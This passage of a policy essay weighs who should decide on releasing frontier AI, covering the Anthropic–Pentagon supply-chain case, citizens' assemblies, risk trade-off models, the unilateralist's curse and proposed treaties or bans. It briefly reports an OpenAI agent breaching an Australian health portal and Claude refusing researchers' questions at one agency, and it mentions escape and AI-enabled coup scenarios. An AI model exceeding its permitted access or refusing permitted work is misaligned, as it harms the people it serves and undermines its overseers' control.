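Lin found the government's case thin. The government's only written rationale was a four-page memo by Michael, dated after Trump's and Hegseth's public announcements. Michael warned in it that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the company showed that it can't see, change or shut down a model once the department has installed it. On 4 March, one day after the designation, Michael wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of a company that had criticised them.

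The D.C. Circuit asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges gave weight to Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and to Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would break its terms. Lin treated similar incidents as minor. She noted that the agency in her case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had used the ordinary commercial version, that Anthropic had worked to fix the problem, and that Amodei had told the department he had no objection to the operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the appeals court also found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply an altered version later.

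Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, puts the department's case well. A company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses leaves commanders unsure whether their tools will follow instructions in battle. The department can reduce this danger, however, because it tests each new version of Claude before using it. It can also buy from another supplier, a right that Lin said nobody disputed. Hegseth went further and told military contractors to end even their civilian business with Anthropic, which is harder to defend.

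Anthropic's two limits should also be treated differently. Whether Claude is reliable enough to choose targets is partly a technical matter, so its developer's warning should count heavily. How far the government may watch its own citizens is a political question that neither a company nor the Pentagon should settle. Congress could settle it by updating the surveillance laws.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

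Meanwhile the government has treated Anthropic as both a threat and a supplier. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, began using Mythos in the spring. On 20 November, a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, Michael told CNBC that its products were "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that he complained of bans on battlefield management and weapons development. Those bans sound much broader than the two limits in Lin's ruling. The article also says that the military used Claude in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

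### Criteria, appeals and pressure on speech

The Cato Institute objects that the executive can remove a model from the market without meeting published criteria or giving public reasons, and that the company cannot appeal. This slightly overstates the problem, since Anthropic sued the Pentagon and won one of its two cases. But the procurement laws in those cases required a written determination, which judges could examine. Export-control law, by contrast, exempts most decisions from the ordinary rules for reviewing federal agencies, so a company that receives an "is informed" letter may have little to argue except that the order is unconstitutional.

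Without criteria, officials can favour their friends. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly gives its own party early access to a powerful model before an election, or delays a release to help a rival company in which the President's family has invested. Competitors would struggle to prove either, because they wouldn't know what standard the government had applied. People who worry about AI-enabled coups have another reason to object, because the body that chose who could use the best models would also command the army.

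Pressure on speech could be harder to detect. A model's answers contain political and moral content, and developers decide what it will discuss. The Cato Institute warns that a president could block a model for being "too woke" and claim the reason was national security. A developer might then change its model's answers in advance to avoid trouble, without users knowing. Neither think tank gives an example of a release review being used this way. Lin's finding of retaliation makes the fear more credible, though the D.C. Circuit rejected the free-speech claim in the parallel case.

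The designation could also make models less safe. In October, 17 former national security officials, including former director of national intelligence Avril Haines, asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports their argument that no company can keep its safety commitments if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes could lead to a designation. They also thought Hegseth had made his decision before finding reasons for it. The signatories had worked for presidents of both parties and knew from experience how much these decisions depend on secret information.

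Defenders of executive control can reply that the threat requires secrecy and speed. An official who publicly explained how a jailbreak worked would also teach it to attackers, and published thresholds might show rivals what American agencies can detect. If a foreign service is already copying a model's weights, a hearing would come too late to stop it. On this view, the government cannot act against such threats without accepting some risk of abuse, and voters can remove a president who abuses the power.

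The reply justifies keeping some evidence secret, but a government can still publish the standard it applies. It can also act first and explain itself to a judge within days. Chip controls are a partial precedent, because regulators often send private letters to exporters before issuing public rules. The need for speed was no excuse in the dispute over military use, because the two sides had been negotiating for months. Lin found no urgency that justified punishing Anthropic before giving it a chance to respond.

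Judges can handle secret evidence too. Since 1978, a special federal court has reviewed requests for foreign-intelligence surveillance in secret. It grants nearly all of them, so a similar court for AI might rarely overrule the executive. But officials would have to write down their reasons before the hearing, and a judge would notice if those reasons had nothing to do with the AI model.

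## The case for a decision by the public

A judge can check whether officials had honest reasons for stopping a model, but the law doesn't settle how much danger everyone else should accept in return for the model's benefits. Some people think that choice belongs to the public. Their argument has four steps:

1. The release of a frontier model can expose everyone to a serious risk, including people who gain nothing from it.
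2. Those people can't escape the risk by refusing to use the model.
3. Nobody may impose a serious risk on people who can't escape it without authorisation from them or from someone who legitimately acts for them.
4. Developers have no such authorisation, so the public should either make the decision or choose who makes it.

The first step depends on the arguments for catastrophic risk. Anyone who accepts those arguments will find the second step hard to deny, because an engineered virus would also infect people who had never used a chatbot. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed for the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

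The third step can't require each person's consent, because a single refusal would stop every airport and power station. Drivers endanger pedestrians who never agreed to the risk, yet hardly anyone thinks driving is wrong. But pedestrians can vote for the legislators who set speed limits and decide who needs a licence. People have to authorise shared risks collectively in this way, and supporters of a public decision want something similar for frontier models.

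### Who should have a say, and over what

The affected-interests principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. A group can't vote on who belongs to it until somebody has settled who may vote, and the principle offers a way to settle that. But whom a decision affects depends on what the group decides, which depends on who votes. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the political philosopher Robert Goodin therefore argues that the principle has to include everyone whom a decision might affect. That scope seems absurdly broad for most decisions, but it fits a model that could help start a pandemic, which could affect people outside the country that decides.

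The principle still needs a limit. A new bakery affects the bakery next door, yet nobody thinks the older shop should get a vote on whether it opens. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, suggest three conditions that strengthen the case for handing a decision to a democratic process:

- The decision has externalities, good or bad, for other people.
- Those people can't easily or reasonably opt out.
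- The effects are large enough to justify the cost of the process.

Changing a chatbot's tone probably fails the third condition, and unhappy users can often switch to another product. Releasing open weights that might help people make biological weapons meets all three conditions. Ovadya and colleagues' own examples include deciding which safety thresholds a model must meet before release.

The philosopher Seth Lazar explains why good intentions don't give a developer the right to decide. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) treats power over other people as the ability to shape their prospects, options or beliefs, including by exposing them to risk. Such power is more worrying when its effects are severe, when it affects more parts of people's lives, and when a few people hold it over many. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar, 2024) argues that those who govern others need justified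 aims, legitimate procedures and the authority to govern. A careful company might have justified aims and follow legitimate procedures but still lack that authority.

Lazar (2022) adds in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that competent members of the community must be able to tell whether others are governing them legitimately. The White House makes that very hard by not publishing its framework for reviewing models. But most of Lazar's examples are systems that directly govern people, such as those that remove social media posts. A chemical company that endangers a town doesn't govern it in the same sense. The argument about authority applies to AI releases only if choosing an acceptable level of risk for millions of people counts as governing them, which seems plausible when the risk is catastrophic.

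The legal scholar Gilad Abiri finds no community that could give developers authority, and calls this the "political community deficit". *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) applies the idea to the "constitution" that Anthropic published in January 2026 to shape the values and behaviour of its model Claude. Abiri praises the company for explaining its reasoning, but says that publishing a document doesn't make its authors accountable to the people it affects. The same is true of a safety framework, since the public can read which risks a company considers tolerable but has no means of changing that decision.

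### How much risk is worth taking

Suppose everyone agreed about how dangerous a model was and how much good it would do. They could still disagree about whether to release it. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones gives a simple model of the trade-off. AI makes people richer every year they use it, but each year also carries a small chance of human extinction. Expected welfare after $T$ years of use is

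$$W(T) = e^{-\delta T} \times u\left(c_0 e^{gT}\right)$$

where $\delta$ is the yearly risk of extinction, $g$ the growth rate, $c_0$ today's consumption per person, and $u$ the value people get from what they consume. The first part is the chance of surviving and the second is how good life is for survivors. Society should stop using AI when

$$\frac{g}{\delta} = \frac{u(c)}{c \times u'(c)}$$

The left side is the growth gained for each unit of risk. The right side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption ($u'(c)$ is the value of a little extra consumption). The value of a year of life rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and extra money does less for them. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States today. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% risk each year, the left side is 10, so society should keep using it until the right side rises from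 6 to 10.

How long that takes depends on a single preference parameter, $\gamma$, which describes how quickly extra consumption loses value. If $\gamma$ is 1, each doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last. If it is 2, each doubling is worth half as much as the one before.

| $\gamma$ | Years of AI use | Consumption at the end, compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
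| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

The groups in this table agree about the growth and the danger and differ only on how much more wealth matters to people who already have plenty. Yet one group would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction, and another would accept no more than 2%. Promising more money can't close this gap. At $\gamma = 2$, today's life is worth 6 units and life with unlimited consumption only 7, so someone choosing between them should refuse any risk above one in seven.

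The decision also depends on facts. If the yearly risk were 2%, the left side would be 5, which is below 6, and society should never start, whatever the value of $\gamma$. But Jones finds that people who care little about extra wealth would accept much larger risks if medical progress from AI also made them live longer, because extinction and early death both take away years of life.

Longer life is the main benefit in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette that Stuart Russell made, and prefers to compare superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Everyone alive today will die eventually, and a superintelligence might cure ageing. In his simplest calculation, people have about 40 years left on average without it and would have about 1,400 with it. If $P$ is the chance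 that it kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy when

$$(1-P) \times 1{,}400 > 40$$

which is true for any $P$ below about 97%.

That calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it. Bostrom also considers waiting while researchers make it safer, and in many cases he finds it best to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. He deliberately counts only people who already exist. Someone who also cared about the future generations that extinction would prevent might refuse even a 1% risk. An 80-year-old would also lose far more from a 20-year delay than a child would.

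An engineer can help estimate the chance of disaster, but has no special knowledge of how to weigh an old person's hope of a cure against future generations. Economists might reply that governments can learn what people value without a vote, since regulators already infer the value of safety from ordinary choices, such as how much extra pay workers want for dangerous jobs. But those workers accept a small risk to themselves and get paid for it, so it takes another value judgement to decide whether the same figure applies to a risk of killing everyone.

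### Cambridge and recombinant DNA

The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, once made a decision of this kind about a new technology. In 1976 Harvard University wanted to build a laboratory there for experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Some scientists feared that the work might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. The National Institutes of Health, the federal agency for medical research, issued safety guidelines that June, but only the researchers it funded had to follow them.

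The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings, and in July the city council called for a three-month halt to the riskier experiments and later extended the halt. The city set up a review board of residents who did not work in the field, including a nurse and a former mayor who ran a heating-oil business. The board spent months questioning scientists on both sides and had them argue their cases before it. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead under stricter rules than the federal ones. The following month the council passed an ordinance that applied to all such research in the city, whoever paid for it.

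The board argued in its report that the pursuit of knowledge can't justify exposing the public to risks unless informed citizens are willing to accept them, which is a version of the consent argument. The case also shows that ordinary people can follow a technical dispute and reach a moderate answer. They delayed the research by about seven months, and Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres for biotechnology.

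This case is weaker evidence that laypeople would refuse something truly dangerous, because the feared microbe never appeared. The residents also had an easier task than an AI panel would, because they were ruling on a known kind of experiment in laboratories that the city could inspect, and it mattered less if another town decided differently. An AI model that escaped from a company's servers, or whose weights were public, could affect people anywhere.

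### Citizens' assemblies and a public constitution

A citizens' assembly applies the Cambridge method to a whole country. The organisers choose members by lottery so that they resemble the population, and give them time to hear experts and discuss the question before making recommendations. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens and a chair recommended legalising abortion in 2017. The electorate made the decision the following year, voting by about two to one to remove the constitutional ban.

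Experiments with AI have given participants much less power. Ovadya and colleagues rate such processes on a scale from 0 to 5, modelled on the levels of automation in self-driving cars. Their own example is a set of rules on persuasion by AI, but the scale can also describe the release of a model:

| Level | What the public process could do about releases |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; the company decides alone |
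| 1 | Advise the company, which interprets the advice as it likes |
| 2 | Write a decision that takes effect unless the company vetoes it under rules set beforehand |
| 3 | Make a binding decision |
| 4 | Start automatically and bind the company, for instance whenever a model crosses a danger threshold |
| 5 | Also control when and how such processes take place |

Meta's Community Forums, where Meta asks representative groups about its AI products, reach level 1. So does Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, the experiment whose results are easiest to compare with a company's own choices. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose principles for an AI model and vote on them. Anthropic trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's own constitution.

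According to Abiri, the two constitutions overlapped by about half. The public's version emphasized objectivity, impartiality and accessibility more. The model trained on it showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on language and reasoning tasks. Ovadya and colleagues report that Anthropic later used one clause from the experiment to train a model that it deployed. Abiri complains that the company's 2026 constitution doesn't mention the experiment or reflect any lessons from it.

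The experiment shows that a company can turn public input into a working model without making it less capable. The differences between the public's principles and Anthropic's are harder to interpret, since principles can differ without conflicting. Someone who asks for accessibility may not object to anything on Anthropic's list. More importantly, the participants considered how a model should behave, but nobody asked them whether Anthropic should release it or how much risk would be too much.

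An earlier article, *Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024), proposed making the public's role compulsory. Citizens would help write a constitution through hearings, assemblies and online consultations, and developers would have to use it to train every frontier model operating in their jurisdiction. Abiri calls this a thought experiment and assumes that training a model on written principles works as its developers claim. If loss of control is the main danger, that assumption is in doubt. A publicly written constitution gives little protection against a model that doesn't follow it, so the public would also need some power over release.

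### The ballot measures of November 2026

Americans have used binding votes to restrict data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on them. They favoured new limits or requirements in 40, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, a small town in North Dakota. Counts vary slightly, and Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) gives 44 restrictive measures.

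Many of the measures stopped short of a ban. The most common kind capped a data centre's electricity demand, typically at 25 megawatts, and some lasted only 180 days. But a measure in Kansas imposed a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives.

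These votes show that people will use a direct say over AI infrastructure when they have one, but not what they think about the release of a model. Redbud Consulting's tracker *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) included only questions about data centres themselves, such as building bans, power caps and zoning. An organiser in Florida said in the Capital B story republished by Mother Jones that people kept bringing up their utility bills. Someone who worries about electricity prices may be happy with ChatGPT. A company that can't build in one town can also train the same model in another.

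Views on data centres and AI are connected, though. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), a report on its exit poll, found that people who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed a local data centre, while those who expected it to help were more open to one. Data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important issue, so the election can't be read as a referendum on AI.

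### Whom people trust to decide

Pollsters often ask whether people are worried about AI or want it to slow down, but far less often ask who should be in charge of it. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) describes a survey that included this question. In March and April 2025, RAND asked 2,000 US adults who they would "trust most to manage and operate" AI systems as the systems became more capable. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight, and none of the above.

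"None of the above" was the most popular answer. Sargent and colleagues treat it as having no opinion, but it could equally mean that people distrusted every option. More than half of those who chose a specific arrangement picked one of the two partnerships. The survey did not offer a citizens' assembly or a public vote, so it didn't measure how many people want the public to decide. Managing and operating a system is also different from deciding whether to release it.

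More recent polls point the same way but don't settle the matter. In a CBS News and YouGov survey of 2,051 US adults on 16–18 September 2026, people wanted companies and the government to manage AI together and tended not to trust companies to manage it responsibly alone (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked 2,140 adults on 24–28 September which party they trusted to handle AI better, and 23% chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Someone who distrusts both parties could favour an assembly, but could also favour independent experts.

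The same poll's best-known result is that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government. In October, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported a poll in which majorities saw risks in AI and fewer people saw benefits. These results give politicians a reason to act, but they don't show whether voters want a regulator, a treaty or a referendum, and none of the pollsters asked people how large a risk they would accept for a particular benefit.

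### The case against democratising AI

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes broad public participation. He argues that most decisions about AI don't need special public authorisation, and that legislatures, agencies and courts already govern the technology. Participation also takes time and money, which can favour people who have plenty of both. It can overlook moral problems or create new ones; for example, a majority may vote for a system that treats a minority badly. It is also a poor remedy for the injustices that lead people to ask for it.

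The first objection is correct for most AI products. A company doesn't need the public's permission to change how it recommends songs, for example. The objection is much weaker for a release that could kill people who never used the product. Ovadya and colleagues' three conditions separate the two cases fairly well, though people would still argue about what counts as a large enough effect.

Himmelreich's point about existing institutions is harder to answer. Elected legislators can already pass a law on frontier models, and that would be a public decision in the ordinary sense. Ovadya and colleagues reply that government action is necessary but not enough, because companies know more, can act sooner and operate in many countries, while politicians may want to entrench their own power. Their argument supports extra democratic checks inside companies, but it doesn't show that an assembly would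 be better than a statute. The US has no law giving officials a general power to refuse releases, which is a reason for Congress to write one.

Himmelreich wants to make the agencies that carry out public decisions more democratic. This is compatible with the fourth step of the consent argument, which lets the public choose who decides. A regulator could satisfy that step if elected legislators created the regulator, told it how much risk to allow and could change its instructions. The argument rules out letting a developer or official choose that level of risk without a public mandate.

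### Ignorance and manipulation

Critics also doubt that the public knows enough. Few voters could tell from safety test results whether a model had crossed a threshold, and the public might ban something useful out of fear or ignore a danger that is hard to picture. Supporters can reply that experts can estimate the risk and citizens can decide whether the benefits are worth it, as the Cambridge board did after months of testimony.

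The two jobs don't separate perfectly, since people who misunderstand a probability may choose a level of risk they don't want. This is a reason to prefer an assembly with time to learn over a quick referendum. Ovadya and colleagues would give a process more power only after testing whether its participants were well informed, whether they deliberated, and whether the process could withstand manipulation. They warn that binding an organisation to the results of a poor process can be risky.

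Money is an obvious means of manipulation. Mother Jones reports that Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds frontier models, spent $474 million in the 2026 midterms on Republicans, conservative groups and candidates who favour AI. It also cites an estimate by Data Center Resistance that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners on the ballot measures by about 100 to 1. The companies and their allies lost nearly all of those votes, so spending more doesn't guarantee a win. But the estimate comes from a group that took sides, and voters may find it easier to resist advertising about their own electricity bill than about a risk they have never experienced.

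A citizens' assembly gives advertisers fewer people to reach, but whoever writes its question and picks its experts can still steer it. For instance, a developer that asked citizens only how to release a model would still decide for itself whether to release it. The organisers should therefore be independent of the developer, and critics of the technology should be able to question the assembly's experts. Choosing members by lottery, paying them and publishing the evidence would also help.

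These safeguards take time. The Cambridge decision took seven months, while developers can replace a model within weeks. An assembly could not examine every new model at that speed, but it could decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and for what benefits. A regulator could then apply that standard to each release. Legislators would have to make the standard binding, because otherwise a company could treat it as advice.

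## The case for international control or a ban

Legislators can make a standard binding only in their own country, but an AI agent can do damage anywhere. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a health data portal belonging to Medicare, its public health insurance scheme, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australians had no vote on how OpenAI supervised its agents or on the American laws that applied to it. Their government can investigate and ask for compensation, but it had no say in the decision to run the agent. Foreign users also had no say when the US government cut them off from Anthropic's models in June 2026.

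Some people conclude, for two reasons, that no single company or state should be allowed to decide on the most dangerous systems. The first is the argument from consent, applied to people in other countries. The second would hold even if every developer and government cared equally about everyone in the world.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose several laboratories could each publish a model that would help people make a dangerous virus. Each will publish only if, by its own estimate, doing so would be good for the world. Since it takes only one laboratory to release the model, the one with the most optimistic estimate decides for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016).

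Let $V$ be the true value of publishing, which in this case is negative. Each laboratory's estimate is $V + d$, where $d$ is a random error, and $F(x)$ is the chance that the error is no larger than $x$. A laboratory wrongly thinks that publishing is good if its error is large enough to outweigh the harm, which happens with probability

$$p = 1 - F(-V)$$

If the errors are independent, all $N$ laboratories hold back with probability $(1-p)^N$. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore

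$$P = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

If five laboratories each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance of a harmful release is $1 - 0.9^5$, or about 41%. It rises to 65% with ten laboratories and 88% with twenty.

Nobody in this example is greedy or careless, so removing the profit from AI would not solve the problem. National regulation might not solve it either. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if everyone defers to national law, the same problem arises between countries, because the country with the most favorable view of a project is the most likely to allow it.

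The formula assumes the result is the same whoever acts, but AI companies release different models with different safeguards. So it applies best when several developers have the same dangerous capability and any of them could publish the weights.

### Shared information and shared mistakes

The 41% figure also assumes that the laboratories make mistakes independently. The table shows the results for five laboratories under other assumptions and with a majority vote instead of each laboratory acting alone.

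| How the five go wrong | Chance that at least one releases | Chance that a majority votes to release |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, 10% of the time each | 41% | 0.9% |
| 10% of the time each, but half of that comes from a flaw they all share | 28% | 5% |
| Always together, 10% of the time | 10% | 10% |
| Independently, but optimism makes each wrong 20% of the time | 67% | 6% |

If the five pooled independent evidence of equal quality and acted on the average, the chance of a wrongful release would fall to about 0.2%, assuming the errors follow a normal distribution. But if they all relied on the same bad test, they would all be wrong together, so extra decision-makers would add no danger and a vote would give no protection. A bias towards optimism, which a race might produce, raises the risk for everyone.

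Frontier developers use similar methods and hire one another's staff, so they probably share some mistakes. An international body would then need independent evidence, because counting votes from people who all relied on the same test would achieve little.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that actors in this position become less willing to act alone. They can share their reasoning first, defer to a vote or an institution, or discount their own estimate of the action's value on the assumption that everyone else is less optimistic. In one example, an actor who can't consult three others should go ahead only if its estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. Letting the tallest person decide would also remove the group's bias towards action, though hardly anyone would accept that rule.

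It is harder to say who should vote. A vote among those able to act excludes everyone else the decision affects. It also excludes people who could have built the technology but chose not to, which biases the vote towards enthusiasts.

Vetoes create the opposite problem. If five states each had a veto over a beneficial release and a 10% chance of misjudging it, at least one would block it 41% of the time. The UN Security Council, where five permanent members have vetoes, often fails to act for a related reason, though national interests also play a large part. A majority vote does better than either extreme in the model, but great powers seldom agree to let others outvote them.

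One objection to this argument is that acting alone has sometimes done good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret study of the Vietnam War, though most colleagues with the same access would probably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues concede that acting alone may have done more good than harm over the centuries, a point taken up in a critical essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*. But they add that people may remember the successes better than the failures. In one failure, Thomas Austin brought a couple of dozen rabbits to Australia for hunting in 1859, and rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

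Armstrong (2016) argues in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the curse is most dangerous where society has no later safeguard against a mistake. A researcher with doubts about a promising drug molecule should usually still pass it on, because later trials exist to catch side effects. Rare disasters, weakly regulated fields and new technologies lack such protection, and Armstrong thought future AI would involve all three. Regulation has since grown, but nobody checks releases on behalf of the whole world.

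### Four forms of international control

Proposals for international control differ in what they would centralise. An inspection agency would check developers that remain independent. A joint laboratory would build advanced AI for its member states. A world monopoly would do the same and forbid anyone else to build it. A treaty could also halt the most advanced work everywhere.

| Form | Who votes | Who verifies | Who enforces |
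|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection agency, like the one for nuclear energy | A board of member states | The agency's inspectors | Member states or the UN Security Council |
| Joint laboratory, like CERN in physics | The states that fund it | The members' own scientists and auditors, inside the laboratory only | Nobody, as far as outside developers are concerned |
| World monopoly, like the Baruch Plan of 1946 | The states that govern it | Its own inspectors, who search for rival projects | The monopoly and its member states |
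| Treaty halting superintelligence | The United States and China, at first | A technical body, plus both countries' inspectors and spies | Any member state, by force as a last resort |

The International Atomic Energy Agency can count nuclear material and report a country that hides some, but it can't close a reactor. Its board refers serious cases to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto a response. An AI agency with similar powers would give countries such as Australia better information and perhaps a seat on the board, but national governments would keep the right to refuse a release.

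CERN, the European physics laboratory, gives each member state one vote in its council, and it has never needed to stop others from building particle colliders. A joint AI laboratory, by contrast, would reduce the number of separate decision-makers only if the leading companies joined it or closed. Its supporters therefore have to choose between allowing rivals and making it a monopoly.

In 1946 the United States proposed such a monopoly for nuclear energy. Its representative, Bernard Baruch, asked the UN to create an authority that would own or control all dangerous nuclear activity. Under the plan, no country could veto punishment for breaking the rules. The Americans would give up their bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted them to disarm first, and the plan failed. A monopoly on advanced AI would face the same dispute, since the leading country would have to give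 up its advantage before it could be sure the others were complying.

### A treaty to halt superintelligence

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, define superintelligence in the treaty as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody knows how much training would produce such a system, they would stop well short of it:

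- The treaty bans any training run that uses more than $10^{24}$ computing operations.
- Between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$, a developer may use only approved methods, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing before training starts.
- Below $10^{22}$, anyone may train a model without permission.

The upper limit is a hundredth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, and some models already on the market exceed it, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty's technical body could make exceptions for safe uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. The authors call their numbers best guesses.

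To enforce these limits, governments would have to find the world's AI chips. Owners would have to keep any set of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a monitored building. Governments would also have to ban research that makes training more efficient, because the computing needed to reach the same ability has fallen by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, training that now takes $10^{24}$ operations would take $10^{22}$ in a little over four years, and nobody would have to report it.

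An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the treaty by consensus. Either country could veto the technical body's decisions, although that body's director could make urgent changes lasting 30 days. The council would also have to agree on every "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, so either country could block inspections of its own sites. The other would then have to rely on its intelligence agencies, so in practice the treaty would depend at least as much on two rivals spying on each other as on an international agency.

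A country that broke the rules would face sanctions and visa bans. If these failed, any member could sabotage the project, seize the chips or bomb the data centre, even in a country that had never signed. The authors want the halt to last, possibly for decades, until researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems. They accept that no government is ready to sign and suggest starting with smaller measures to build trust.

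The treaty would protect Australians from some dangerous systems without giving them a vote. Other members could suggest amendments, but the council would decide which countries to invite to its discussions.

### A ban as a position of its own

People can support a ban without trusting any agency to judge AI systems one by one. A ban forbids starting a certain kind of project, so nobody has to decide whether a particular company deserves permission.

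In October 2025, researchers, public figures and others began signing a statement that called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. Scher and colleagues report that the statement attracted tens of thousands of signatures within months.

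Either scientists or the public could therefore keep the ban in place, and supporters would say this is right for something that might kill everyone. But somebody would still have to decide how many scientists must dissent to prevent a consensus, and whether "the public" means one country or the world.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 (Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*) and introduced it in Congress on 23 September. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and separately pause other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Because it combines these two measures, some descriptions call the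 bill permanent and others say it lasts until a new agency exists. After the pause, developers would need federal approval before deploying advanced systems.

The bill is stricter than the 2025 statement because agreement among scientists would not lift the ban. A later Congress could still repeal the ban.

The definition of superintelligence also matters, and the sponsors changed how they described it. The summary from the announcement by Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. The release that accompanied the bill, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers systems that exceed human performance across most domains. An official could argue that some models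 already on sale meet the first definition, but it would be much harder to argue that they meet the second. Both versions also cover any system able to disempower humanity, but officials might not recognise that ability until it was too late. The pause on advanced AI would reduce this danger for as long as it lasted.

Under the bill, violators could go to prison for up to 20 years. Several employees of AI companies endorsed it anyway. One of them, Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, said in a personal capacity that an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. The bill's sponsors introduced it in a Republican-controlled Congress, where it has little chance of passing.

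A ban in the United States alone would also gain little time. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The bill therefore directs the government to seek international agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence projects abroad. Someone who fears superintelligence but expects other countries to refuse such agreements still has a strong reason to oppose the ban, because less careful developers might continue the work.

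### Offers to slow down together

Some of the companies' leaders say they would slow down if others did. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, quotes Dario Amodei as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too. It also says that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing. Amodei later published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In September, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reported that technology executives were urging the UN to act.

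These conditional offers are easy to make, because every company can keep its word without slowing down. For the offers to work, someone has to arrange for the companies to slow down at the same time and then check that they have.

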